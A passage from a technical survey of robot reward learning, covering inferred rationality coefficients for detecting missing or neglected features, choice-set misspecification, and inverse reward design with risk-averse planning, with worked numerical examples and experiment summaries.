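Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer it together with the reward weights w. After a demonstration τ, the robot updates a joint belief:

$$P(w, \beta \mid \tau) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau'))}\; P(w,\beta)$$

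If a candidate reward makes the demonstration look good, that reward with a high β fits best. If none does, the best fit is a β near zero, where every candidate predicts the same random behaviour, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's belief about the weights. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of w at 1 because the size of β would otherwise be meaningless.

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup of coffee and there are three routes. One keeps clear of the laptop, another stays close to the table, and the third does neither but keeps clear of the person. The robot has no feature for distance to the person. It considers two rewards: one subtracts 1 from any route that fails to avoid the laptop, and the other subtracts 1 from any route that strays from the table. It starts with both rewards equally likely, and β equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3. After three demonstrations, Bayes'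 rule gives these probabilities:

| Routes demonstrated | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | The laptop reward is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear of the laptop, three times | 7% | 20% | 73% | 95% |
| Clear of the laptop twice, clear of the person once | 39% | 42% | 20% | 76% |
| Clear of the person, three times | 79% | 20% | 0.2% | 50% |

In the last row, the robot has learned nothing about which reward is right. It has good reason to suspect that both are wrong, but it can't tell from this what is missing.

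Noise can also make a low β probable. If a person takes each of the three routes once, perhaps because the arm is hard to steer, the probability of β = 0 rises to 57%. Every sequence of routes is equally probable at β = 0, so a low β alone does not distinguish three different routes, which look like fumbling to a human observer, from three identical detours, which look deliberate.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf down to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. β was correctly low for every candidate reward when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, because the robot had no feature for that distance.

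Two other tests went less well. In one, the person was in a different place, and some of the routes that avoided them also avoided the laptop. From those routes, the robot became confident that the demonstrator meant to avoid the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best trajectory under the robot's feature lowers the cup to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and it needed all 12 together to recover the right weight.

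The warning can thus miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist. Bobu and colleagues expect missed gaps to become more common as the list of features grows, because some combination of features will usually explain any one input. The learner can then detect a gap only from many varied inputs that no single reward explains.

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. To react in time, the robot needs a quicker estimate of β. It compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

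$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's height. If someone pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 straight down, so the estimate is 2/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. If they push 1 downwards and 3 sideways, the estimate is 2/(2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. The second push is a wasteful way to lower a cup, so the person probably wanted something else, unless their hand slipped.

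The robot can estimate the probability that its features explain a push, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution of $\hat\beta$ for pushes that the robot's features could explain and another for those they could not. The robot uses these distributions to estimate the probability for a new push, and changes its reward weights less when that probability is low.

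Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its motion ended up closer to the desired one with this cautious updating than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. People also noticed less unintended learning with cautious updating. Cautious updating keeps the robot from learning something false, such as a new preference about height from a push meant to straighten the cup, but it doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

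### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. More demonstrations of the whole task would not separate what matters from how to trade it off against everything else, and they would seldom include bad states, such as a cup directly above a laptop.

Instead, the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, they start with the cup above it and lead the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. Bobu and colleagues call this a feature trace. A neural network φ gives each state a value from 0 to 1, and they train it with the same formula used for preference comparisons, applied to states:

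$$P(s \text{ has more of the feature than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Every earlier state on a trace should have more of the feature than every later one. Training also treats the feature values at the starts of all traces as equal, and does the same for the ends, so that separate traces share a scale. A few traces provide many comparisons for training. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length contain 7,410 ordered pairs. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it could not explain earlier to update that weight.

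An expert first taught a real robot arm six features, including distance to the table, the cup's tilt and how close the arm comes to a person. The learned features mostly resembled the true ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from any trace. The hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, only roughly matched the true one. Bobu and colleagues trained on either positions or orientations, because training on both together worked poorly due to accidental correlations.

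They then compared the method with maximum-entropy learning of a neural reward from demonstrations, in three tasks that each had one unknown feature. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces, but the rewards built from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data and led to better trajectories.

Twelve people who didn't know the method also taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. When combined with an expert's corrections, these features still gave more accurate rewards than the baseline with expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may not be able to name what bothered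 them, and if it was "comfort", it is unclear where a trace should start.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. People teach the features one at a time and then give demonstrations to set the weights. This approach worked better than learning the whole reward function from demonstrations in most cases, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

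A learner can also infer a reward without a feature list. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly distorted versions of them, and to rank trajectories as the person does. With six inputs from simulated people, their method did about as well as one that had all the relevant features from the start.

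That removes the problem of a missing feature but not of a neglected one. If a teacher happens to pass close to the laptop, the robot is trained to rate that path above a similar one further away. Without named features, the robot also has more difficulty telling the person what it is unsure about.

### Features that exist but fail to generalise

Asking for a new feature whenever β is low can be wasteful. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop in one place, and someone then moves the laptop. The robot's network learned its features from the positions of everything on the table, so it may still avoid the laptop's old spot. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, no existing feature explains the push. If the robot then learns a second laptop feature, it will need a third after the next move, and adding features makes accidental correlations more likely.

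In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues have the robot check whether it already has the feature. The robot takes its original trajectory and the corrected one, shifts both back to where the object used to be, and re-estimates β for each feature. If one feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature along with the object. If none does, the feature is probably missing, so the robot asks the person to teach it.

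In their simulated example, a laptop has moved and a vase has not. Near the laptop's new position, both features are zero before and after the correction. After a shift to the old position, the push lowers the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stays at zero. The robot concludes that the feature that changed belongs to the laptop.

This demonstrates the idea but does not test how often it works. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and someone has to choose the threshold below which β counts as low. Lourenço and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. For example, the walker who imagines a wall would have a low β in an open corridor even if the robot's features were complete.

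### Options the person never had

Behaviour can also look irrational because the learner is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

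The Boltzmann model contains this assumption in its denominator, which sums over every option the person could have chosen. Suppose a locked gate that the robot doesn't know about blocks the way right in the corridor. The person sees the gate, knows about both prizes and goes left. At β = 0.05, a robot that started at 50% becomes 98% sure that the person doesn't know about the +100 prize. If it knew that the only options were going left and standing still, it would stay at 50%, because someone who can't go right would behave the same whether or not they knew about the prize.

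Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with lava and a goal, with 24 runs for each kind of error. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earns than it would with the right set of options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Does the person have the best option? | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
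| All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and some others | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, and the proof is short. When a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, any loss to the robot from assuming the first set when the second is true equals its gain from assuming the second when the first is true. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

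The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person can take only two bad routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. The robot's set omits the other bad route but includes shorter and safer ones, so the robot infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when the person dislikes both. Such failures were rare, since the median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the worst case reached 24.7.

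Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a set that includes everything the person could do also includes the options they rejected. This guards against the problem in the last row but not the one in the fourth. In another of their gridworlds, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that never reaches it and avoids all the lava. The extra option led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67. The locked gate causes the same kind of error. Inferring what a person wants therefore depends partly on knowing what they can do and which options they notice.

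### Finding neglected features from their variance

In the coffee cup example, the robot does have a feature for distance to the laptop, but the teacher paid it little attention. A single β doesn't help much, because the teacher was careful about the cup's tilt and less careful about the distance. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues introduced Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which uses their separate rationality coefficient for each feature to find which features the teacher neglected.

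How much a feature varies across demonstrations can indicate whether the teacher neglected it. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 degrees and passes the laptop at 10, 25, 40, 15 and 35 centimetres. The sample variances are 1 for tilt and 162.5 for distance. The teacher seems to have controlled the tilt but not the distance. However, the two variances are not directly comparable, because they are in different units and some features naturally vary more than others.

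ASQ therefore needs to know what variance to expect. For every subset of the features, Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who attends to that subset and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw 10 of these demonstrations and record each feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when they don't. A hypothesis H is a set of neglected features, and its probability given the observed variances is

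$$P(H \mid \sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_k^2) \propto P(H)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 0 if feature i is in H and 1 otherwise. Say the observed variance in laptop distance is 8 times as likely if the teacher neglected that feature, while the variance in tilt is only a tenth as likely if they neglected the tilt. With equal starting probabilities, the four hypotheses have relative scores of 8 for the laptop alone, 1 for neither, 0.8 for both and 0.1 for the tilt alone. The robot is then 81% sure that the teacher neglected only the laptop.

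The product assumes that the variances are independent once the neglected features are known, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often false. The number of hypotheses also doubles with each added feature. A feature may also vary because the teacher doesn't care about it. To avoid pointless questions, ASQ first uses a language model (GPT-5.2) to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drops the rest.

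This filter supplies a normative assumption that behaviour alone cannot provide. It works for laptops and hot coffee, but it would screen out an unusual preference, such as keeping the cup away from a particular apple. The variance test can also wrongly treat a feature as well taught, because the variance will be low if the teacher always passes the laptop at the same uncomfortable distance out of habit, or if the laptop happens to stand far from every route.

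### Asking for demonstrations of the neglected feature

Once ASQ has picked the likely neglected features, the robot uses a template sentence to name them, saying for example that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. It then asks for more demonstrations that focus on those features, and a teacher who cares about the laptop will show that preference in the new demonstrations.

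The two sets of demonstrations share one reward function but have separate rationality coefficients. In the first set, the neglected features get a low β and the others a high one. In the new set, it is the other way round. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives the usual maximum-entropy gradient with an extra factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \beta_i\,\big(\bar\phi_i - \mathbb{E}_{w,\beta}[\phi_i(\tau)]\big)$$

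If β for the laptop is near zero in the first set of demonstrations, that set hardly affects the laptop's weight, and the new demonstrations determine it. Merker and colleagues choose the high and low values of β by testing them on simulated people.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, and then up to five targeted ones. ASQ generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, and it did nearly as well as a version that was given the neglected features. It kept an advantage when the experimenters added four irrelevant objects. Neglecting the distance to the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to be good on that one. Real teachers are a harder test, because the simulated teachers followed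 the same model that the robot used to interpret them.

Merker and colleagues ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm holding a mug. The experimenters told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed a trajectory using its current reward, so the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the neglected feature. The experimenters combined each person's new demonstrations with the same initial set and measured how the normalised true reward changed.

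| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and it did significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001). Workload and preference did not differ significantly between the methods. People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had wrong, although some liked having a concrete path to correct.

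The improvement depends heavily on the reweighting, which Merker and colleagues applied in the main comparison only where the robot had named a feature. Without it, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When they reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that reweighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the study shows the value of knowing what people were attending to more than it shows that explanations lead to better demonstrations.

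People changed their behaviour after an explanation. They mostly reported focusing on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. But naming a feature doesn't tell people what the robot needs to learn about it, and they also differed more from each other on the named feature. Some took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and came closer to it, while others moved as far away as they could.

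The study's biggest limitation is that the robot always named the right feature, so the variance test remains untried on real teachers' demonstrations. A wrong diagnosis would waste a question and make the robot discount good evidence about a feature the person had taught well, while trusting careless evidence about the one they had neglected.

### Using the diagnosis to ask better questions

Asking for more demonstrations requires more work from someone who has already struggled to control everything at once. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues published a follow-up that uses preference comparisons instead. The robot chooses each pair of trajectories to learn as much as possible about the reward weights.

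The usual approach starts from what the robot believes after the demonstrations, which is a problem if they were misleading. Suppose careless demonstrations have left the robot 95% sure that the laptop doesn't matter, and each answer the person gives is three times as likely if the laptop matters as if it doesn't. After three answers, the robot is only 59% sure that the laptop matters. If it had started at 50%, it would be 96% sure. A robot that is already confident about whether the laptop matters is also less likely to ask, because it expects to learn little from the answer.

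The follow-up uses the diagnosis to correct the starting belief. It approximates the belief after the demonstrations by a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and then edits it according to the type of feature:

| Type of feature | Starting belief about its weight |
| --- | --- |
| Well taught | Keep what the demonstrations suggest |
| Underspecified | Discard it and treat all values as equally likely |
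| Irrelevant | Close to zero, more firmly if the language model is sure |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the ordinary rule for choosing informative questions picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. The robot can also name these features and ask the person to focus on them when comparing the trajectories.

In two simulated scenes with 20 combinations of neglected features, the edited belief gave 13.0% more normalised reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. The Gaussian approximation alone made results slightly worse, and correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much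 of the gain came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features.

If the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and does worse until the answers provide a new one.

In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, asking people to focus on that feature helped at first, but performance later declined. Someone who compares two paths only by their distance to the laptop reveals nothing about how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup level. The robot keeps increasing the laptop's weight, and because the length of the weight vector is limited, the other weights shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns but have not tested this.

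A study with 12 people tested the edited belief and the explanations, using 10 questions for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. Each significantly improved the reward (p < 0.001), by similar amounts when used alone and by more when used together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, people did not significantly prefer the explanations, and some disliked having to ignore the rest of the task.

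Explanations helped people who started from the unedited belief, but in simulation they eventually made that method worse. One plausible reason is that the simulated people weighed all the features perfectly when nobody directed their attention, which real people probably can't do.

As in the first study, the robot had the correct diagnosis. The initial demonstrations also came from a simulated teacher, so the experiment tested the questions but not the whole process from careless teaching to repaired reward. People who answered questions reported far less physical demand than those who had moved the arm by hand in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

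Merker and colleagues ran some of the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. Simulated demonstrations had neglected one feature at a time. When that feature was distance to the cat, the arm still carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat after 10 questions with the standard method than with the edited belief. When the neglected feature was whether the knife pointed at the cat, the two methods produced much the same behaviour, because the available trajectories varied so widely in direction that even random questions were informative about that feature.

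## Treating a written reward function as evidence: inverse reward design

People often neglect part of what they want, both when they demonstrate a task and when they write a reward function. An engineer who doesn't think of lava, for example, in effect gives it a weight of zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that the robot should not conclude from the zero that the engineer is indifferent to lava. In a world without lava, a weight of −10 would have produced the same behaviour, so she had no reason to write it. Her weights for dirt and grass did affect what the robot would do there, so they are much better evidence of what she wants.

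### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts: a true reward, a model of the world, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the agent would behave under each. The designer picks a proxy that she expects to produce good behaviour in that world. This world is called the training environment here, even if nothing learns in it. Singh and colleagues earlier used this framework to study agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward that deliberately differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited, and that her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

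Inverse reward design works backwards from the proxy to the true reward. Its central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting behaviour earns a lot of true reward in the training environment. With a linear reward, the probability of a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi(\tau \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]$$

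Here $w^*$ denotes the true weights, $\tilde M$ the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals of an agent that follows the proxy there. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with proxies as the options, and β measures how well the designer chooses among them. The proxy's weights matter only through the behaviour they produce.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing the proxy:

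$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(w')\big)\, dw'$$

where $\tilde\phi(w')$ is the average feature totals under another possible proxy w′.

Suppose the robot in the training environment can reach the target in three steps over grass or five over dirt, and each step costs 1. Grass costs either nothing extra or 2 more per cell, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The engineer can choose a proxy that leads the robot over grass or one that leads it over dirt, and she chooses dirt. With β = 1, she would do this 12% of the time if grass were harmless (dirt returns −5 and grass −3) and 98% of the time if it were costly (dirt returns −5 and grass −9). After seeing this choice, the robot is 89% sure that grass is costly. Neither route contains lava, so the probability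 of each possible lava weight is unchanged.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums over every proxy the designer could have written. Each proxy requires solving a planning problem to find out how the agent would behave under it, and there are infinitely many proxies if the weights can be any real numbers. The constant also changes with $w$, so it has to be recomputed for each candidate reward, whereas Bayesian methods can often ignore a normalising constant because it is the same for every hypothesis. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, because the posterior also has its own normalising constant.

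Leaving out the constant $\tilde Z$ would badly distort the inference. Suppose one candidate reward gives every trajectory 5 more points than another does. Both rank trajectories identically, but without $\tilde Z$ the first would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely at β = 1. Including $\tilde Z$ cancels this advantage because the constant grows by the same factor.

The constant also depends on which proxies the designer considered. If nine of the engineer's ten possible proxies led the robot over dirt, her choice of one of those nine would make the robot only 65% sure that grass is undesirable, instead of 89%. The same problem arises with the shopper who didn't notice the cheaper peanuts.

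### Sampling proxies or pretending to have demonstrations

One approximation replaces the integral with a sum over N randomly sampled proxies plus the candidate itself:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_i)$$

where $\phi_w$ and $\phi_i$ are the feature totals from optimising the candidate and the i-th sampled proxy. (The published formula leaves β out of the first term, presumably by mistake.) The robot can plan for the N samples once and reuse the results, but it has to plan again for each new candidate.

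Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate w in the sum helped. A likely reason is that no proxy produces better behaviour according to w than w itself, at least if the agent plans perfectly. If all the sampled proxies do badly according to w, leaving out w's own term makes the sum far too small, and w then looks far too likely.

Their other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies. With equal starting probabilities, the posterior is

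$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\left(\int \exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))\,d\tau\right)^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{\exp(w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))\,d\tau}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction in brackets is the probability of one demonstration with features $\tilde\phi$ in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Raising it to the power β, which is larger when the robot assumes a more reliable designer, gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the features, and learns as though someone had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

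In the grass example, the two calculations agree exactly at β = 1, and at β = 3 both give a 99.8% probability that grass has negative reward. They can differ more in larger environments, because the second approximation counts trajectories, such as wandering in circles, even if no proxy would produce them.

### Planning for the average or for the worst

Suppose the robot considers three equally likely weights for lava: −10, 0 and +1. The training environment contains no lava, so each weight keeps a probability of one third. The robot then enters a world where it can cross one lava cell and reach the target in 4 steps, or take a safe path of 8 steps. Each step reduces the reward by 1.

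| Lava weight | Return from crossing | Return from going round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +1 | −3 | −8 |
| Average | −7 | −8 |
| Worst | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lava. With linear rewards, this is the same as planning with the average weight, which is −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty that the inference preserved. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) nevertheless uses the average for planning and mentions risk-averse planning as an alternative.

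The objection is not decisive, because crossing is the better bet if the three weights really are equally likely and the reward captures everything the engineer cares about. The stronger reason for caution is that the starting probabilities are a guess. Nobody had thought about lava, so there was no good reason to give −10 a probability of one third instead of one half. At one half, the robot would go round the lava even when planning for the average.

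Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. They sample a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best return under the least favourable sample:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\, \min_{w_i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)$$

In the example, this robot goes round. A more cautious version lets the worst sample change at every step:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\, \sum_{t} \min_{w_i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

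Taking the worst case over a whole trajectory and taking it at each step can lead to different choices if there are two unfamiliar terrains. Suppose each step adds −1, and a 4-step path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. The robot has two sampled rewards, one that gives lava −10 and ice 0, and another that gives lava 0 and ice −10. The worst return for the whole trajectory is −14. Taking the worst case at each step gives −24, although neither reward gives the path a return that low. If the safe path took 20 steps, only the step-by-step planner would use it.

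The step-by-step version is also simpler to compute. It gives each state a fixed pessimistic reward, so ordinary planning works. The whole-trajectory version can't assign rewards to states separately, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they had only a limited set of samples. Step-by-step planning only requires each dangerous terrain to get a low weight in at least one sample, while whole-trajectory planning requires a single sample that gives low weights to all of them. If each of three terrains independently gets a low weight in a third of the samples, only one sample in 27 gives low weights to all three.

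### Worst compared with what

Choosing the trajectory with the best worst case is awkward because adding the same constants to every trajectory's features can change the choice, even though it leaves both approximate posteriors unchanged. This happens because the constants get multiplied by different weights in different samples. Choosing the trajectory with the best average doesn't have this problem.

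In the lava example, suppose the robot measures every return relative to that of crossing. Crossing then scores 0 whatever the reward for lava is. Going round scores +6, −4 or −5, so its worst case is −5, and the cautious robot crosses the lava. If it measures returns relative to going round, crossing scores −6, +4 or +5, so its worst case is −6, and the robot goes round, although the world and the designer are the same. With any two options, the cautious robot chooses whichever one serves as the zero point unless the other is better under every sampled reward.

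Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore say that worst-case planning needs a reference point, and they tried three:

- **The starting state.** The robot gives its starting state the same value under every sampled reward. It tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain about everything else.
- **The training features.** The robot compares a trajectory with the average features that the proxy would have produced in the training environment. When uncertain, it tries to reproduce what it would have experienced there.
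- **The other available trajectories.** The robot subtracts $\log \int \exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\tau))\,d\tau$ from the return under each sample. This gives the log-probability of the trajectory under that reward, so the robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under all of them.

In the lava example, all three lead the robot to go round. The decision is close for the last one, where the worst scores are about −6 for crossing and −5 for going round. In the preliminary comparison, the training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test worlds, where the robot could usually find a path like those it would have taken in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

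Lazzati and Metelli minimise regret, which uses another reference point, the best policy under each reward. Crossing has a regret of at most 6 and going round at most 5, so the robot goes round. If the worst lava weight were −8 instead of −10, crossing would have a regret of at most 4 and the robot would cross. A robot that compares the original returns would still go round, because the worst return is −12 for crossing and −8 for going round. Regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so minimising it leads to less cautious behaviour when the possible harm is modest.

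### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld called Lavaland, with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They generated the maps at random, with a preference for neighbouring cells of the same kind, and measured how often the robot's path touched lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used one of the two approximations and then planned cautiously.

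In the side-effect condition, one of four in the experiment, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the training maps gave no information about lava's weight. The robot that took the written reward literally drove through lava when that was the shortest route, while the robots that used inverse reward design usually avoided it.

The reward-hacking condition used two sensors, each with features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one identified a lava cell as the target and the other identified it as grass. Suppose a proxy puts all its weight on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. The literal robot then heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target. Inverse reward design considers a reward that puts the same weight on the other sensor just as likely, because both rewards would have led to the same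 behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore prefers the cell that both sensors identify as the target.

The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for any terrain type. Each cell instead produced a 50-dimensional observation drawn from a Gaussian that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had again forgotten about lava.

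In the raw-observation condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains mapped observations directly to rewards. The results were similar to those in the simpler conditions. Many different weights on the 50 observed numbers would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass, and because some of them penalise the observations that lava produces, a cautious planner can avoid lava without any concept of it.

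In the classifier condition, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used those labels. Every method did worse, including the literal robot. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave each lava cell one of the other three labels, and a single lava cell labelled as the target could attract the robot. If each lava cell had an independent one-in-five chance of being labelled as the target, a map with ten lava cells would have an 89% chance of containing at least one false target.

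Inference was also harder for inverse reward design in this condition. The behaviour it learned from came from planning on the labels, which depend nonlinearly on the observations. It had to explain this behaviour with a linear reward on the observations while also estimating the uncertainty in that reward.

These experiments show that the method can detect when a written weight is uninformative, even if the designer never defined the relevant feature. They are weaker evidence that it recovers what people want. No people wrote the proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked them uniformly at random in the two simpler conditions, which they also used to choose the planning method before the main experiment. The measure was contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

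### Caution about good surprises

A worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. In the lava example, raising the most favourable weight from +1 to +100 would increase the average return from crossing to 26, but the robot would still go round because the worst case would still be −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up.

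For a robot that can't ask, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise between the average and the worst case. They point out that a car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that refuses to cross an unfamiliar floor pattern is merely useless. Their method, BROIL, maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

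where ψ measures how well policy π does under reward R. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst outcomes, so at α = 0.95 it covers the worst 5%. The user sets λ, from 0 for full caution to 1 for the plain average. In the lava example, if CVaR covers the worst third, crossing scores −7λ − 14(1 − λ). This is better than −8 only if λ is above about 0.86.

BROIL can use a posterior from inverse reward design, although Brown and colleagues' experiments used other sources of uncertainty. In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts without knowing how much damage ageing parts would cause. The policy that maximised average return never replaced them. Giving some weight to the worst outcomes greatly reduced the losses in those cases while lowering average return only slightly.

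Another of their experiments confirms how much the reference point matters. A demonstrator in a small gridworld reached the exit over white cells only, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. Two robots then planned from the same posterior and with equal caution (λ = 0). The robot that looked only at its own returns took a short cut through a red cell, because some of the likely reward functions penalised white cells too, which made the long way round look risky as well. The robot that compared its returns with the demonstrator's avoided red completely.

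*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which adapts BROIL to policy-gradient learning, notes that a robot comparing its returns with a demonstrator's can imitate the demonstrator where it is unsure about the reward and still do better where it is confident. For a written proxy, the behaviour that the designer saw in training could be the baseline instead.

### Linear rewards and the cost of planning

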